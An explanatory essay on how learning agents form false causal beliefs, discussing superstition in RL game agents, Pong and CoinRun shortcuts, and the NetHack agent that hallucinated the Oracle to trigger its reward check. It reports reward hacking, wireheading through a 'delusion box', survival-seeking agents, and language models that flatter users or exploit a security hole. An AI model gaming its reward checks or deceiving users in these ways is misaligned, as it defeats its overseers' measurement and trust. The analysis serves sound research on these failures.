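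Even in a fully visible game, a learner has to distinguish an action that earned a reward from one that merely preceded it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes this as separating skill from luck. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) includes a small test of this, in which the agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the agent gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a fair coin flip decides the reward, so the last action should get no credit. Of the methods compared, only the paper's own and the advantage (the value of an action minus the average value of the situation) gave that action no credit.

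A simple learner can credit an action for a reward that came from luck. Suppose it credits its last action with the reward received minus the average reward of 0.5. On the luck branch, the action gets +0.5 after a win and −0.5 after a loss. These credits cancel over many games, but three wins in a row strengthen a useless action three times. Li and colleagues avoid this by comparing the reward with the one a different action would have produced with the same luck. On the luck branch the two rewards are always equal, so the action gets zero credit even after a win.

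### Whether experience corrects the error

An agent that overrates an action will take it again and so collect evidence against it. Suppose the agent saw two flashes in its first five self-destructions, which gives an estimate of 0.4, but the true rate is 0.1. After 50 more tries, it will have seen about 7 flashes in 55, and its estimate will be about 0.13. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate would switch sooner, about ten tries after the first five. By then its estimate would have fallen to 0.2, level with actions that were followed by one flash in five tries, and it would move on to one of those, which it also overrates.

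An underrated action gets no such correction. In the same example, about 11 of the 18 actions showed no flash in their first five tries. An agent that estimates their value at zero has no reason to try them again. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* proves that a bias towards underestimation remains even when learners choose a poor-looking option less often instead of avoiding it altogether.

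An agent can keep self-destructing even after practice has corrected its overestimate of self-destruction, because it may still underestimate the other actions. Suppose an agent has learned from the confounded recordings and now plays for itself, always choosing the action with the highest estimate. If each flash is worth 1, it starts with estimates of 0.66 for self-destruction and 0.15 for everything else, so it presses self-destruct. Its own explosions have no connection with the energy level, so the first estimate falls towards 0.22, which is still above 0.15. The true figure for everything else is also 0.22, but the agent never tries anything else, so that estimate is never corrected. The agent now predicts the result of exploding accurately and still explodes at every opportunity. A few random presses would end this, and so would a penalty of more than 0.07 for each explosion.

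How much the agent loses by destroying itself therefore matters a good deal. By the earlier calculation, a curious agent that restarts at once and already knows everything within reach can lose as little as 0.01 by dying. Such an agent loses little by keeping the habit, even after its estimates have become nearly accurate. The habit is then a superstition, behaviour kept up because it happened to come before a reward that it did not cause.

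People keep such habits too when rewards come easily. In *The Development of Superstitions in Uncontrollable Environment*, Lu, Teng and Zhang (2024) had 281 people type four-key sequences to find gems, which appeared at random at rates between 10% and 90%. Players felt more in control the more gems they got, but this feeling levelled off above a rate of about 50%. Those who got more gems also tried fewer different sequences, so they were less likely to discover that every sequence worked equally well.

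An error can also remain because training ends. If an agent's estimates stop changing after five tries of each action, it will keep acting on its two lucky flashes for as long as it runs. This is probably the easiest way for a belief based on coincidence to persist, because designers often stop training before they release an agent.

How easily an agent can test a belief also affects how long it lasts. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) compares two false beliefs that might deter crime. One is that lightning strikes criminals. Patient young people will try a few crimes, find that lightning is no more likely to strike them, and abandon the belief. The other comes from the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person leapt into a river and counted as guilty if they sank. The rule deters false accusations if people believe that the innocent float. An accuser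 could test that belief only by accusing an innocent person after a crime, and when crimes are rare, the knowledge would seldom be useful. Fudenberg and Levine show that even patient, rational learners may never run such a test.

By this reasoning, a false belief about a button the agent can press at any time should be fragile, like the belief about lightning, but one about what the button does in a room near the end of the game should last longer, because the agent rarely gets there and gains little from knowing.

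### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

If the agent's behaviour keeps recreating the confounded pattern, more play will not correct the belief. Suppose the agent can see when the ship is sluggish, which always means low energy, and uses this to estimate the points from flying on. But its model of the flash includes only the button. A flash is worth 1, and flying on brings 0.1 points when the ship is sluggish and 1 point otherwise. This example leaves out all later rewards.

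Suppose the agent explodes whenever the ship is sluggish and at no other time. It sees a flash after 90% of its explosions and in 5% of other moments. Because its model leaves out energy, these are its best estimates of how likely a flash is when it explodes and when it flies on. They imply that an explosion is worth 0.9, while flying on is worth 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 in a sluggish ship and 0.05 + 1 = 1.05 in a normal one. By these estimates, the agent should explode when the ship is sluggish and fly on otherwise, which it already does. In reality, flying on in a sluggish ship would bring 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so every explosion loses 0.1.

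Economists call such a steady state a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define it by two conditions. The agent's behaviour must be the best available given its belief, and its belief must fit the resulting data better than any other belief it can hold. If Q(·|a) is the true distribution of results after action a, Q_θ(·|a) is the distribution under belief θ, and π(a) is how often the agent takes action a, the best-fitting belief minimises

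Σ π(a) · D( Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a) )

where the sum runs over all actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as the belief fits the facts worse. The weight π(a) is what allows errors to last. An action that the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so a belief can be completely wrong about it and still fit perfectly. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the definition to settings in which actions also change the situation that the agent faces next, as they do in games.

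Random button presses corrected the agent that learned from recordings, but they help little here. If the sluggish-ship agent does the opposite of what it intends 5% of the time, its estimates move only from 90% and 5% to 75% and 6%. It still prefers to explode in a sluggish ship and to fly a normal one. Its model pools the few explosions at normal energy with the many at low energy, so the low-energy explosions largely determine the estimate. The agent would have to include sluggishness in its model or learn only from presses forced at random moments.

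In this example the model is too simple to represent the truth, or "misspecified". *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) proves that a learner can hold false beliefs even when its model can represent the truth. The learner chooses x and observes a result y = α + βx plus random noise. It can represent any α and β, and it updates its beliefs correctly. But it can't separate α from β unless it varies x enough.

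For instance, let the true rule be that a setting x gives an average result of y = 1 + x, and let the payoff be y − x². The best setting is then 0.5, with an average payoff of 1.25. A learner that believes y = 2x will choose x = 1 and expect a result of 2. The true average at that setting is also 2, so the learner sees no sign of its error, and its average payoff stays at 1. Small changes in its belief shift the setting slightly, but Kaji and colleagues show that these shifts shrink too fast for the learner to discover the true rule. Under their conditions, a learner that cares only about the current payoff settles on a wrong slope for almost every true rule. The result applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as a throttle. An agent that has a few separate buttons and presses each one now and then gets much more varied data.

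### A 2026 theory of misaligned language models

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use the same mathematics to explain why language models flatter, invent facts and deceive. They argue that these behaviours are rational under a false model of the world, rather than errors left over from training. If so, correcting the reward might not be enough to stop them. The same could be true of a ship that destroys itself because it falsely believes this causes the flash.

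Their main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The model can agree or correct the user. Agreement earns a reward with probability p_S and correction with probability p_H. Xu and colleagues assume that the model can't learn these two numbers separately. It has one number, θ, and believes that agreement pays off with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ. If it agrees a share π of the time, the best-fitting value is

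θ = π · p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

and it prefers to agree whenever θ is above 0.5. Let agreement earn a reward 60% of the time and correction 90%. A model that always agrees learns θ = 0.6, concludes that correction would pay only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. It escapes if it corrects users in more than 20% of cases. When both actions usually earn a reward, the model can get stuck on either, and when both usually fail, it alternates. Correction is the only lasting outcome when p_H is above 0.5 and p_S below it.

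The derivation is sound, but the trap depends on the assumption that the two chances add up to 1. An agent with a plain table of action values doesn't link them, so it can learn 0.6 and 0.9 separately once it has tried both actions enough. Xu and colleagues also prove that an agent with a correct model corrects users whenever correction yields more reward. It is still unknown whether real language models link the two rewards in this way.

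They ran six language models through 50-step games in which the user was always wrong. They varied both reward probabilities over a ten-by-ten grid and showed each model its ten most recent choices and rewards. The models mostly corrected users where the theory predicts it and mostly agreed with them in the opposite corner of the grid. Their behavior varied from run to run when both rewards were likely, and they switched between correcting and agreeing most often when both were unlikely.

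A much simpler rule gives a similar picture. Under "win-stay, lose-shift", an agent repeats an action that earned a reward and switches after one that did not. The human players in the gem game leaned the same way. The rule involves no beliefs about rewards at all, and its results are easy to calculate:

| Chance of reward for agreeing / correcting | Prediction of Xu and colleagues | Share of agreement under the simple rule | Share of steps with a switch under the simple rule |
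|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.9 | Always corrects | 10% | 18% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | Always agrees | 90% | 18% |
| 0.9 / 0.9 | Stuck on either | 50%, in long runs of one action | 10% |
| 0.2 / 0.2 | Alternates | 50% | 80% |

The rule doesn't fit all the results. With chances of 0.4 and 0.6, a model following it would still agree 40% of the time, but the median rate of agreement in that quarter of the grid was close to zero. A model that weighs all ten remembered rewards would probably come closer to that result, again without treating the two rewards as opposites. The short memory also makes it easy to get stuck, because a model that has agreed ten times in a row no longer has any record of how often correction was rewarded. Xu and colleagues measured only choices, so a more direct test would be to show a model only its rewarded agreements and ask how often correction would be rewarded.

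Their second experiment, on deception, is weaker evidence. The models could report a security hole for 10 points or exploit it, which gained them 100 points if it worked and lost them 100 if they got caught. Exploiting is the better choice only when the chance of getting caught is below 45%. One group of models exploited the hole almost every time, even when they were certain to get caught. The researchers take this as proof that failure can't correct a false belief. But they had told these models in the prompt that the risk was below 10% and that they "rarely update this belief, even after failures", so the models may just have been following instructions. The researchers also told the cautious group that safety was the highest priority, which changes the goal as well as the belief.

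A third group was told to estimate the risk from experience, between 10% and 60%. These models exploited the hole less often as the real risk rose, although they often failed to stop completely once it passed 45%. Behaviour was completely decoupled from the real risk only in the models whose prompts had fixed the answer in advance, although Xu and colleagues describe behaviour in the experiment as a whole that way.

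## Have game-playing agents been observed acting on false associations?

Researchers have observed several game-playing agents relying on associations that fail when the game changes. Cases where an agent wrongly expects its own action to cause something are much harder to document. The best candidate is an agent that invests its points and then runs to a far corner to wait for the payout. The researchers who found it called this superstition, borrowing the word from an experiment on pigeons.

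### Pigeons fed by a clock

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described an experiment in which a food hopper swung within reach of a hungry pigeon for five seconds at regular intervals, whatever the bird did. Six of the eight birds developed routines so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly in counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

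Skinner thought that each bird became more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food appeared. The bird was then more likely to be doing the same thing at the next feeding, which strengthened the habit further. Intervals of 15 seconds between feedings worked very well, and intervals of a minute worked much less well. During a longer wait, the bird repeats the action more times without getting food, which weakens the habit.

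Once formed, a habit could last a long time. One bird that hopped from its right foot to its left made more than 10,000 hops after Skinner stopped the food. The hopping came back when he restarted the timed feeding. After he let it die out again and restarted the feeding once more, the bird began walking around the cage and never went back to hopping, as one would expect if chance determines which habit forms. Skinner wrote that the bird behaves "as if there were a causal relation" between its behaviour and the food. The "as if" is an important qualification, because he counted movements and did not measure what the bird expected.

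Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the test and recorded what each bird did in every second between feedings. Four of their pigeons got food regardless of their behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging about eight. The most striking movements, such as turning in circles and flapping, came mostly soon after a feeding. Food rarely followed them directly, so it is hard to see how food could have strengthened them. In the last seconds before food, all four birds ended up pecking at the wall around the food opening.

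How the birds came to peck is an even bigger problem for Skinner's account. In the first sessions, three of the four birds usually had their heads in the food opening when food arrived. Pecking then abruptly replaced this habit, although by Skinner's reasoning the food should have strengthened it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, although it had never pecked before. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the situation produces certain behaviours, such as feeding movements when food is due, and that reward only selects among them.

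Skinner stood by his observation. In a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, he says he repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration. His original paper is too short to settle the matter. It doesn't report the number of sessions or how closely each behaviour preceded the food, as Steele (2019) points out in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*.

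Skinner argued that pigeons repeat useless actions because food happened to follow those actions earlier. His explanation may suit software better than it suits pigeons, because a program has no instinct to peck when food is due that could explain the repetition instead. The update rule for the value function also uses only the order of events, not whether one caused another.

### The agent that waited in a corner

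In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained agents on four small games whose rewards lead away from the best way to play. They used A2C, a standard method that learns a policy and a value function together from the score alone. In DeceptiCoins, a nearby coin leads the agent onto a path with fewer coins in total. In WaferThinMints, each mint is worth a point until the tenth, which kills the agent and subtracts 20 points. In Flower, flowers become more valuable if the agent leaves them alone. The agent's score fell as it learned to pick them faster.

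The agent developed the corner habit in the fourth game, Invest. In this game, the agent collects a few coins and can then give points to one of three bankers, who disappears and later returns with more.

| Banker | Takes | Pays back | Delay in game steps | Profit per 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 4.0 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 1.7 |

Early in training, the agent bumped into all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. It then learned to avoid them, because paying them loses points at once and the return comes much later. It gave up Blue first, then Red, then Green. Later it discovered that paying Green brings a return, but it never went back to Red, who offers the best terms, so it failed to learn the real causal link between paying Red and the later return.

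All five training runs ended with the same odd routine. The agent collected the coins, paid the Green Banker, ran to a corner on the far right and waited. When the banker came back, it ran over, paid again and returned to its corner. Bontrager and colleagues noticed that the trip to the corner took about as long as the payout took to arrive. If the trip takes nearly all of that 30-step wait, the trip back takes almost as long again, so the agent invests about half as often as it could by staying next to the banker. It still averaged 69.6 points, more than five of the six planning programs the researchers also tested, which can simulate the game ahead. The sixth scored 190.

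Bontrager and colleagues assume that the agent once wandered off after investing and happened to be in that spot when the payout came. When they retrained the agent, it developed the same routine with a different spot. This is consistent with an accident early in training and makes it unlikely that the spot has any advantage, but it doesn't show what the agent expects to happen there.

The agent may expect a payout only if it goes to the corner, which would be a false causal belief. It may also be using the run to track time. An agent that sees only recent frames can't tell how long ago it invested, but it can estimate this from its distance from the banker. Bontrager and colleagues suggest this explanation, writing that the agent could "embody the delay through movement". Or it may have no expectation about the corner and go there only because nothing in training made it stop.

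A first test would be to save the game just after an investment, hold the agent next to the banker, and track its value estimate until the payout, which would still arrive on time. If the estimate stayed low beside the banker but rose in the corner, the agent would have a false expectation about how its position affects the payout. If the estimate was the same in both places, running to the corner would be just a habit.

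A difference would not quite rule out that the agent runs to the corner to tell the time, because elapsed time is a confounder. As time passes, the agent is more likely to be in the corner and the payout gets closer. A second test would therefore retrain the agent with a countdown on the screen. If the agent still ran to the corner, it would not be doing so to tell the time.

Bontrager and colleagues reported neither test. They relied on scores, videos and the repeated training. A2C produces a value estimate at every step, so the first test would have needed little extra work. Superstition is a reasonable guess, but they did not establish it.

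Ubisoft changed how it trained its agents because of the risk that they would learn false associations. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) describes agents for a three-a-side skating game. Each reward is shared by the whole team, which is also penalized whenever the other team earns one, so a player can gain or lose points for events it had no part in. Citing the result from Invest, Iskander and colleagues enlarged the batch, the amount of play used for each update of the network. This should reduce errors from coincidence, since averaging over four times as much independent play halves the random error, but it should not reduce errors from a confounder.

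Iskander and colleagues also blocked any button that could not work at that moment, which they considered essential for overcoming superstition. Before this change, training was unstable, and agents that received penalties ended up doing nothing. Perhaps those agents had learned to associate their own button presses with penalties that the other team caused, but the researchers don't report checking this. They also don't compare large batches with small ones, so it is unknown whether the larger batches prevented any superstition.

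### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

The evidence is firmer for agents that learn to rely on the wrong clue. In Atari's Pong, the built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by watching the opponent's and hardly needs to look at the ball, which also flickers on the screen.

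An earlier hint of this came from *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), which compared Pong agents trained against two different opponents. Agents often reached the winning 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training against an opponent that always followed the ball. The agent trained against an opponent that followed the ball only as it approached never got past 15 in 10,000 rounds. The paper suggests that the first opponent's paddle served as an extra sign of where the ball was. That may be right, but the second opponent could also have been harder to beat.

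Delfosse and colleagues found more direct evidence because they built an agent whose decisions a person can read. The agent lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and chooses a button with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

They then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Their readable agent and ordinary neural-network agents had both been winning by about 16 or 17 points, and both fell to the level of random play. The agents had never seen a screen with the opponent missing in training, and an unfamiliar image can itself make a neural network play worse. This is less of a concern for the readable agent, because its tree already showed that it was following the opponent's paddle.

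The researchers fixed this by training the readable agent without any information about the opponent. It then won the normal game by 17.5 points on average and could also play against the invisible opponent, so it had never needed to watch the other paddle.

Importance maps, a common tool for inspecting agents, had not revealed the problem. These maps highlight the parts of the picture that affect an agent's choice. They marked both paddles and the ball, so the agents seemed to be playing for sensible reasons. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) had used a similar technique on an agent that won more than 95% of its Pong games, and found that as the ball approached, the agent's choices depended on little except its own paddle. The paper concluded that the agent had adapted too closely to one predictable opponent, but such a map can't show how an agent uses the parts it highlights.

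High scores had not revealed the problem either. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with language-model agents that use tools. An agent may run a needless web search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so rewarding only correct answers can fail to correct the habit.

### Games that became easier

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for such shortcuts in other Atari games. They used HackAtari, a set of altered versions, and focused on changes that simplify a game and should not trouble a player who understands it. In Kangaroo, for example, one change removes the enemy monkeys. Agents of several designs, trained only on the original games, lost much of their score on the simpler versions, while people showed no such drops.

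The contrast suggests that the agents, unlike the people, depended on some feature of the original game that the change removed. This finding is narrower than the claim about human intelligence in the paper's title.

More recently, in *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 15 of the games they had rebuilt from scratch so that they could change the rules directly. When they tested the agents on altered versions, they found similar drops in scores in most cases, even in some games that had become simpler. In several games, changing only what the objects looked like was enough to lower scores.

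These drops in score have different explanations. An agent that fails when an enemy changes shape had recognised the enemy by its shape, which was reasonable when the shape never varied. An agent that keeps collecting a bonus after it becomes a penalty has had no chance to learn the new rule. *JAXtari* warns that some alterations change the goal or the best strategy, so a lower score doesn't always reveal a shortcut. Hiding the opponent in Pong is a better test because the ball behaves as before and a player who watches it can still return it.

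### Coins and buzzsaws that were not there

An agent can also respond to an object that isn't there. In 2020, researchers examined an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game that others have used to test which goals agents learn. A character has to run past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin in randomly generated levels. The coin is the only source of reward, so the agent's value function is roughly an estimate of its chance of finishing the level. The researchers looked for moments when a step turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted, and traced which part of the image was responsible.

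In one case, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's actions, and it still failed to finish only about one in 200 levels.

To check that they had understood the network, the researchers edited it so that it would no longer detect buzzsaws. The share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. The part of the network they had identified therefore helped the agent avoid buzzsaws, which an importance map alone could not have shown.

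Agents trained on only 100 fixed levels relied on less reliable clues. They finished more than 99.9% of those levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones. One agent's value estimate rose smoothly during a level, apparently because the agent had memorised how many steps were left. Its network also responded to irrelevant background objects, which can show that the coin is near in a fixed level but don't help predict where it is in a new one.

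### Which errors are about causes?

The agents in Pong and those trained on only 100 levels of CoinRun relied on correlations that held throughout their training. An agent can follow the opponent's paddle without expecting anything false about its own buttons, just as someone can use a barometer to predict rain without thinking that the needle causes it. Many of the failures in altered Atari games are probably of this kind, although a drop in the total score doesn't show which clue the agent used. The imaginary coin and buzzsaw do involve false beliefs, but about what is on the screen rather than what an action does.

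None of these agents has clearly shown the error in case B. Only the agent in Invest behaves as if it were wrong about the effect of its own action, and we cannot tell whether it is without the tests described above. We also cannot tell with the skating agents, because nobody measured what they expected.

All these agents learned from a score or another reward for success, and none from curiosity alone, so they are limited evidence about the ship. The payout in Invest is worth the same every time, so each one can strengthen the habit again. But a curious agent soon stops getting any reward from a flash that always looks the same, which leaves much less time for a habit to form around it.

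A curious agent might also correct a false belief sooner, because it gets a bonus when its predictions are wrong. Suppose its network is certain that an explosion will turn the screen white (1), but the screen stays black (0). The bonus is the squared error, which is 1, the same as for a flash the network was certain wouldn't come. The agent would get a bonus each time no flash appeared, until the network learned that explosions don't cause flashes. It might therefore blow up its ship more often at first, then stop having a reason to once the network had corrected the belief. Experiments with agents that learn only from the score can't show whether this happens.

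## What happens when an agent can change what its reward reads from the screen?

In some games, a small program checks the screen to determine whether the agent has succeeded. If the agent can change what the screen shows, it can collect the reward without doing the task. The best-documented example comes from NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game drawn in text symbols. The agent's task was to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon. Instead, it stayed near the entrance, ate a hallucinogen, and waited until the game drew a nearby monster as the Oracle.

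### A reward made from a language model's preferences

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method of the same name that turns a language model's common sense into an intrinsic reward before the agent starts to play. When an agent finds its first key, nothing in its experience suggests that the key might open a door, but the language model has been trained on text about keys.

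NetHack shows a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues collected screens from the games of earlier agents, showed the language model Llama 2 about 500,000 pairs of messages, and asked which of the two was the better sign of progress. The model could also choose neither. They then trained a small network to give every message a number r that reproduces these choices as well as possible, using the formula

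P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If one message scores 1 point more than another, the formula predicts that Llama 2 prefers the higher-scoring message 73% of the time. With a lead of 2 points, it predicts 88%. Messages about opening doors, descending stairs and killing small monsters scored highest. Messages about kicking the player's kitten scored very low.

During play, the agent earns the score of each message it sees. Klissarov and colleagues set the lower half of the scores to zero. They divided the rest by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the current game, so a second sighting earns an eighth of the first. Without this division, the agent got stuck seeking objects its controls did not let it use. Llama 2 never sees the agent's game or chooses its actions.

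Agents trained on the bonus alone reached a higher game score than agents trained directly on the score. They killed their pet in about a third of games, compared with 99% for agents trained on the score, which rewards killing it.

### The search for the Oracle

The Oracle task comes from *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which describes software that connects learning agents to the game. The Oracle is between the fifth and ninth levels of a dungeon whose layout changes every game. Reaching it earns the agent a single large reward, which Klissarov and colleagues set at 50. No earlier agent had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations.

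| Training reward | Success rate | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0% | Nothing useful |
| Motif's bonus alone | 0% | To explore and fight cautiously |
| Both added together | About 30% | To hallucinate the Oracle, almost always on the first level |
| Both, with a reworded prompt for Llama 2 | Not stated as a number | To go down the dungeon and find the Oracle |
| Both, with success counted only when not hallucinating | Lower than with the original check | To find the real Oracle in some games |

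The rates in the first three rows come from D'Oro's *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*. ("Wireheading" means manipulating one's own reward signal, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.) *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later collection of such stories, reports a 40% success rate for the combined rewards.

The trick works because, as D'Oro explains, the software decides that the agent has arrived by checking only whether the Oracle's symbol is in a cell near the player's symbol. It does not check which level the player is on or what is really in that cell.

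The agent runs in circles on the first level, sometimes for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appears. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which makes its character hallucinate. From then on, the game draws each monster as a different, randomly chosen one. The agent had been attacking monsters, but now it stands next to one and leaves it alone. Eventually the game draws that monster as the Oracle, and the software gives the agent the reward.

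A NetHack player who read this account doubted that it could work. The game has about 385 kinds of monster, so the chance of hallucinating the Oracle on any one turn is tiny. Reaching a 30% chance would take around 137 turns beside a live monster, and a beginner's character would rarely survive that long.

One of the two lead researchers looked again and found that pressing Enter makes the game redraw the hallucinated monsters without passing a turn. The monster can't attack, so the agent can keep pressing until the Oracle appears, which should take about 385 presses on average. The learning environment normally deducts 0.001 for an action that does not advance the game's clock, so 385 presses would deduct less than 0.4 from a reward of 50. The researchers had watched the agent play but missed the key press that made the trick practical, and the original paper described an agent that might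 not survive the encounter.

Trial and error could find such a long sequence because Motif's bonus rewards parts of it. Killing monsters scores well, and two of the 20 or so messages that Klissarov and colleagues list as the most preferred are questions about whether to eat a corpse. An agent trained on the bonus is therefore rewarded for killing monsters and trying to eat them long before it first hallucinates. Llama 2 did not need to devise the trick, and there is no evidence that it did.

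Klissarov and colleagues had also changed the controls so that the agent could eat the items it carried, which the standard software prevented for most items. This may have encouraged eating in general, but it is probably not the main reason for the trick, because agents that had other exploration bonuses and presumably the same controls made no progress on the task.

The reworded prompt meant nearly the same as the original, yet the agent trained with it went down the dungeon as intended. The rewording made no noticeable difference on the ordinary task of maximising the score. This one example shows that a small change in wording can determine whether an agent cheats, but not how often that happens.

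### Can two good rewards add up to a bad one?

Klissarov and colleagues call what happened "misalignment by composition", meaning that an agent behaves acceptably when it trains on either of two rewards alone, but in unwanted ways when it trains on their sum. D'Oro suspects the same could happen to chatbots, since developers often train them on several rewards at once.

The task reward was probably never well behaved. It gave 50 for a hallucinated Oracle from the start, but an agent that dies early or wanders aimlessly never gets that reward. The agent trained on the task reward alone didn't cheat, but it didn't do anything useful either. D'Oro acknowledges this by describing the two separately trained agents as "either an incompetent or a competent one". Motif's bonus gave the agent the skill to exploit the existing flaw.

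The last row of the table supports this reading, because adding the rewards was harmless once the check was sound. The researchers kept both rewards but changed the check so that a hallucinated Oracle no longer counted, and the resulting agents sometimes found the real Oracle.

Two sound rewards can still combine badly in principle. Suppose a designer pays one reward for each staircase the agent takes and another for staying healthy, and the agent has three possible ways to play:

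| Way of playing | Staircase reward | Health reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go deep into the dungeon | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fight carefully near the entrance | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Walk up and down the first staircase | 8 | 8 | 16 |

An agent trained fully on either reward alone would play sensibly, though recklessly or timidly depending on the reward, but the sum of the two favours walking up and down the first staircase. The problem here comes from combining the rewards, because pacing on the stairs is not the best way to earn either one separately.

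Researchers could test which account fits NetHack better by training an agent on Motif's bonus until it plays well, then continuing with the task reward alone. If the agent still learned to hallucinate the Oracle, the task reward would be enough to explain the cheating. Klissarov and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Was the agent deceived?

The character in the game hallucinates, but the program that controls it only has to learn, correctly, that eating a yellow mold, standing beside a monster and pressing Enter tends to bring a reward. If an experimenter forced those actions at suitable moments, the reward would follow far more often than if the agent did something else. Klissarov and colleagues write that the agent learned "to dream of the goal state", which suggests that it mistook a monster for the Oracle, but it could have learned the behavior without making that mistake.

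The agent's behaviour also gives some evidence that it isn't mistaken. While the character hallucinates, NetHack displays "Hallu" at the bottom of the screen and the agent stops attacking monsters, so it evidently responds to some sign that the situation has changed. This doesn't prove that the agent represents the difference between a real Oracle and a false one, but it doesn't need to, because both earn the same reward.

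The designer who wrote the check wrongly assumed that the Oracle's symbol always marks the Oracle's location, but the symbol can also appear elsewhere when the player hallucinates. Similarly, in the ship's game, a designer might want to reward cleared levels but detect them by looking for a white screen. If an explosion also turns the screen white, the agent will blow up its ship because doing so earns the reward. As in case A, the designer has to fix the reward, because the agent is right about what the button does.

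In a 2018 Doom experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a world model, a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent discovered movements that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting and could even make a fireball disappear as it formed, but these movements don't work in the real game. Unlike the NetHack agent's training, this agent's training rested on a false causal belief, because the world model predicted that certain movements would put out fireballs. An agent that relies on this belief in the real game gets hit, whereas the NetHack agent gets its reward.

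### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) had described this kind of opportunity in theory in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which at first changes nothing, but the agent can program it to alter those observations.

They ask what four idealised agents would do once they had explored enough to suspect that such a box exists. One seeks reward, which arrives as part of what it observes. It can simply program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would do perfectly in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the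 latest when

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that earns an average of 0.5 honestly will switch by the time it is 67% sure of the box, while one that earns 0.9 may not switch until it is 91% sure. An agent that does badly at the real task has more reason to switch, which would apply to one with little chance of reaching the fifth level of a dungeon.

Ring and Orseau's second agent is designed to observe that it has reached a goal, and it can use the box to produce those observations. Another is rewarded for correct predictions, so it programs the box to produce observations that are easy to predict. Only the agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence.

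This conclusion is too favourable to curiosity. The knowledge-seeking agent chooses the actions whose results are hardest to predict, and the theory behind it models the world as a program with no true randomness. In a world with real noise, the agent would face the noisy-TV problem even though it resists the delusion box.

The name "delusion box" also overstates how mistaken the agents are in the theory. Ring and Orseau point out that the reward-seeking agent can still reason and receive information, because it has to replace only its reward. Agents that seek a goal or correct predictions have to replace their view of the world, and so blind themselves.

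In a second part of the paper, the environment can also rewrite the agent's own program. A reward-seeking agent that already receives the maximum reward from its box then has nothing to protect except its program, so it behaves like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. Like a curious agent, it has a reason to keep its ship intact only if an explosion would end its reward.

Ring and Orseau offer arguments rather than full proofs, and their agents are too powerful for any computer to run. Their theory describes which behaviour earns the most reward, but not whether a real agent will discover it. In NetHack, the agent with only the task reward had the same opportunity to cheat as the successful agent, but never found it.

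### Tampering with what a reward measures

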